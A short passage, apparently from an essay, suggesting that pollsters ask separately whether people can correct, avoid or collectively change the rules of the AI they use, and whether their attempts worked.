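Pollsters could learn more by asking separately whether people can correct the AI they use, whether they can avoid AI they don't want, and whether they think people like them could change the rules together. They could then ask who had tried any of these things and whether it had worked. Someone who has never tried and someone who has tried five times and failed might both tell Pew they have no control, but only the second has had the kind of experience that made Hiroto's students stop reaching for the knob.
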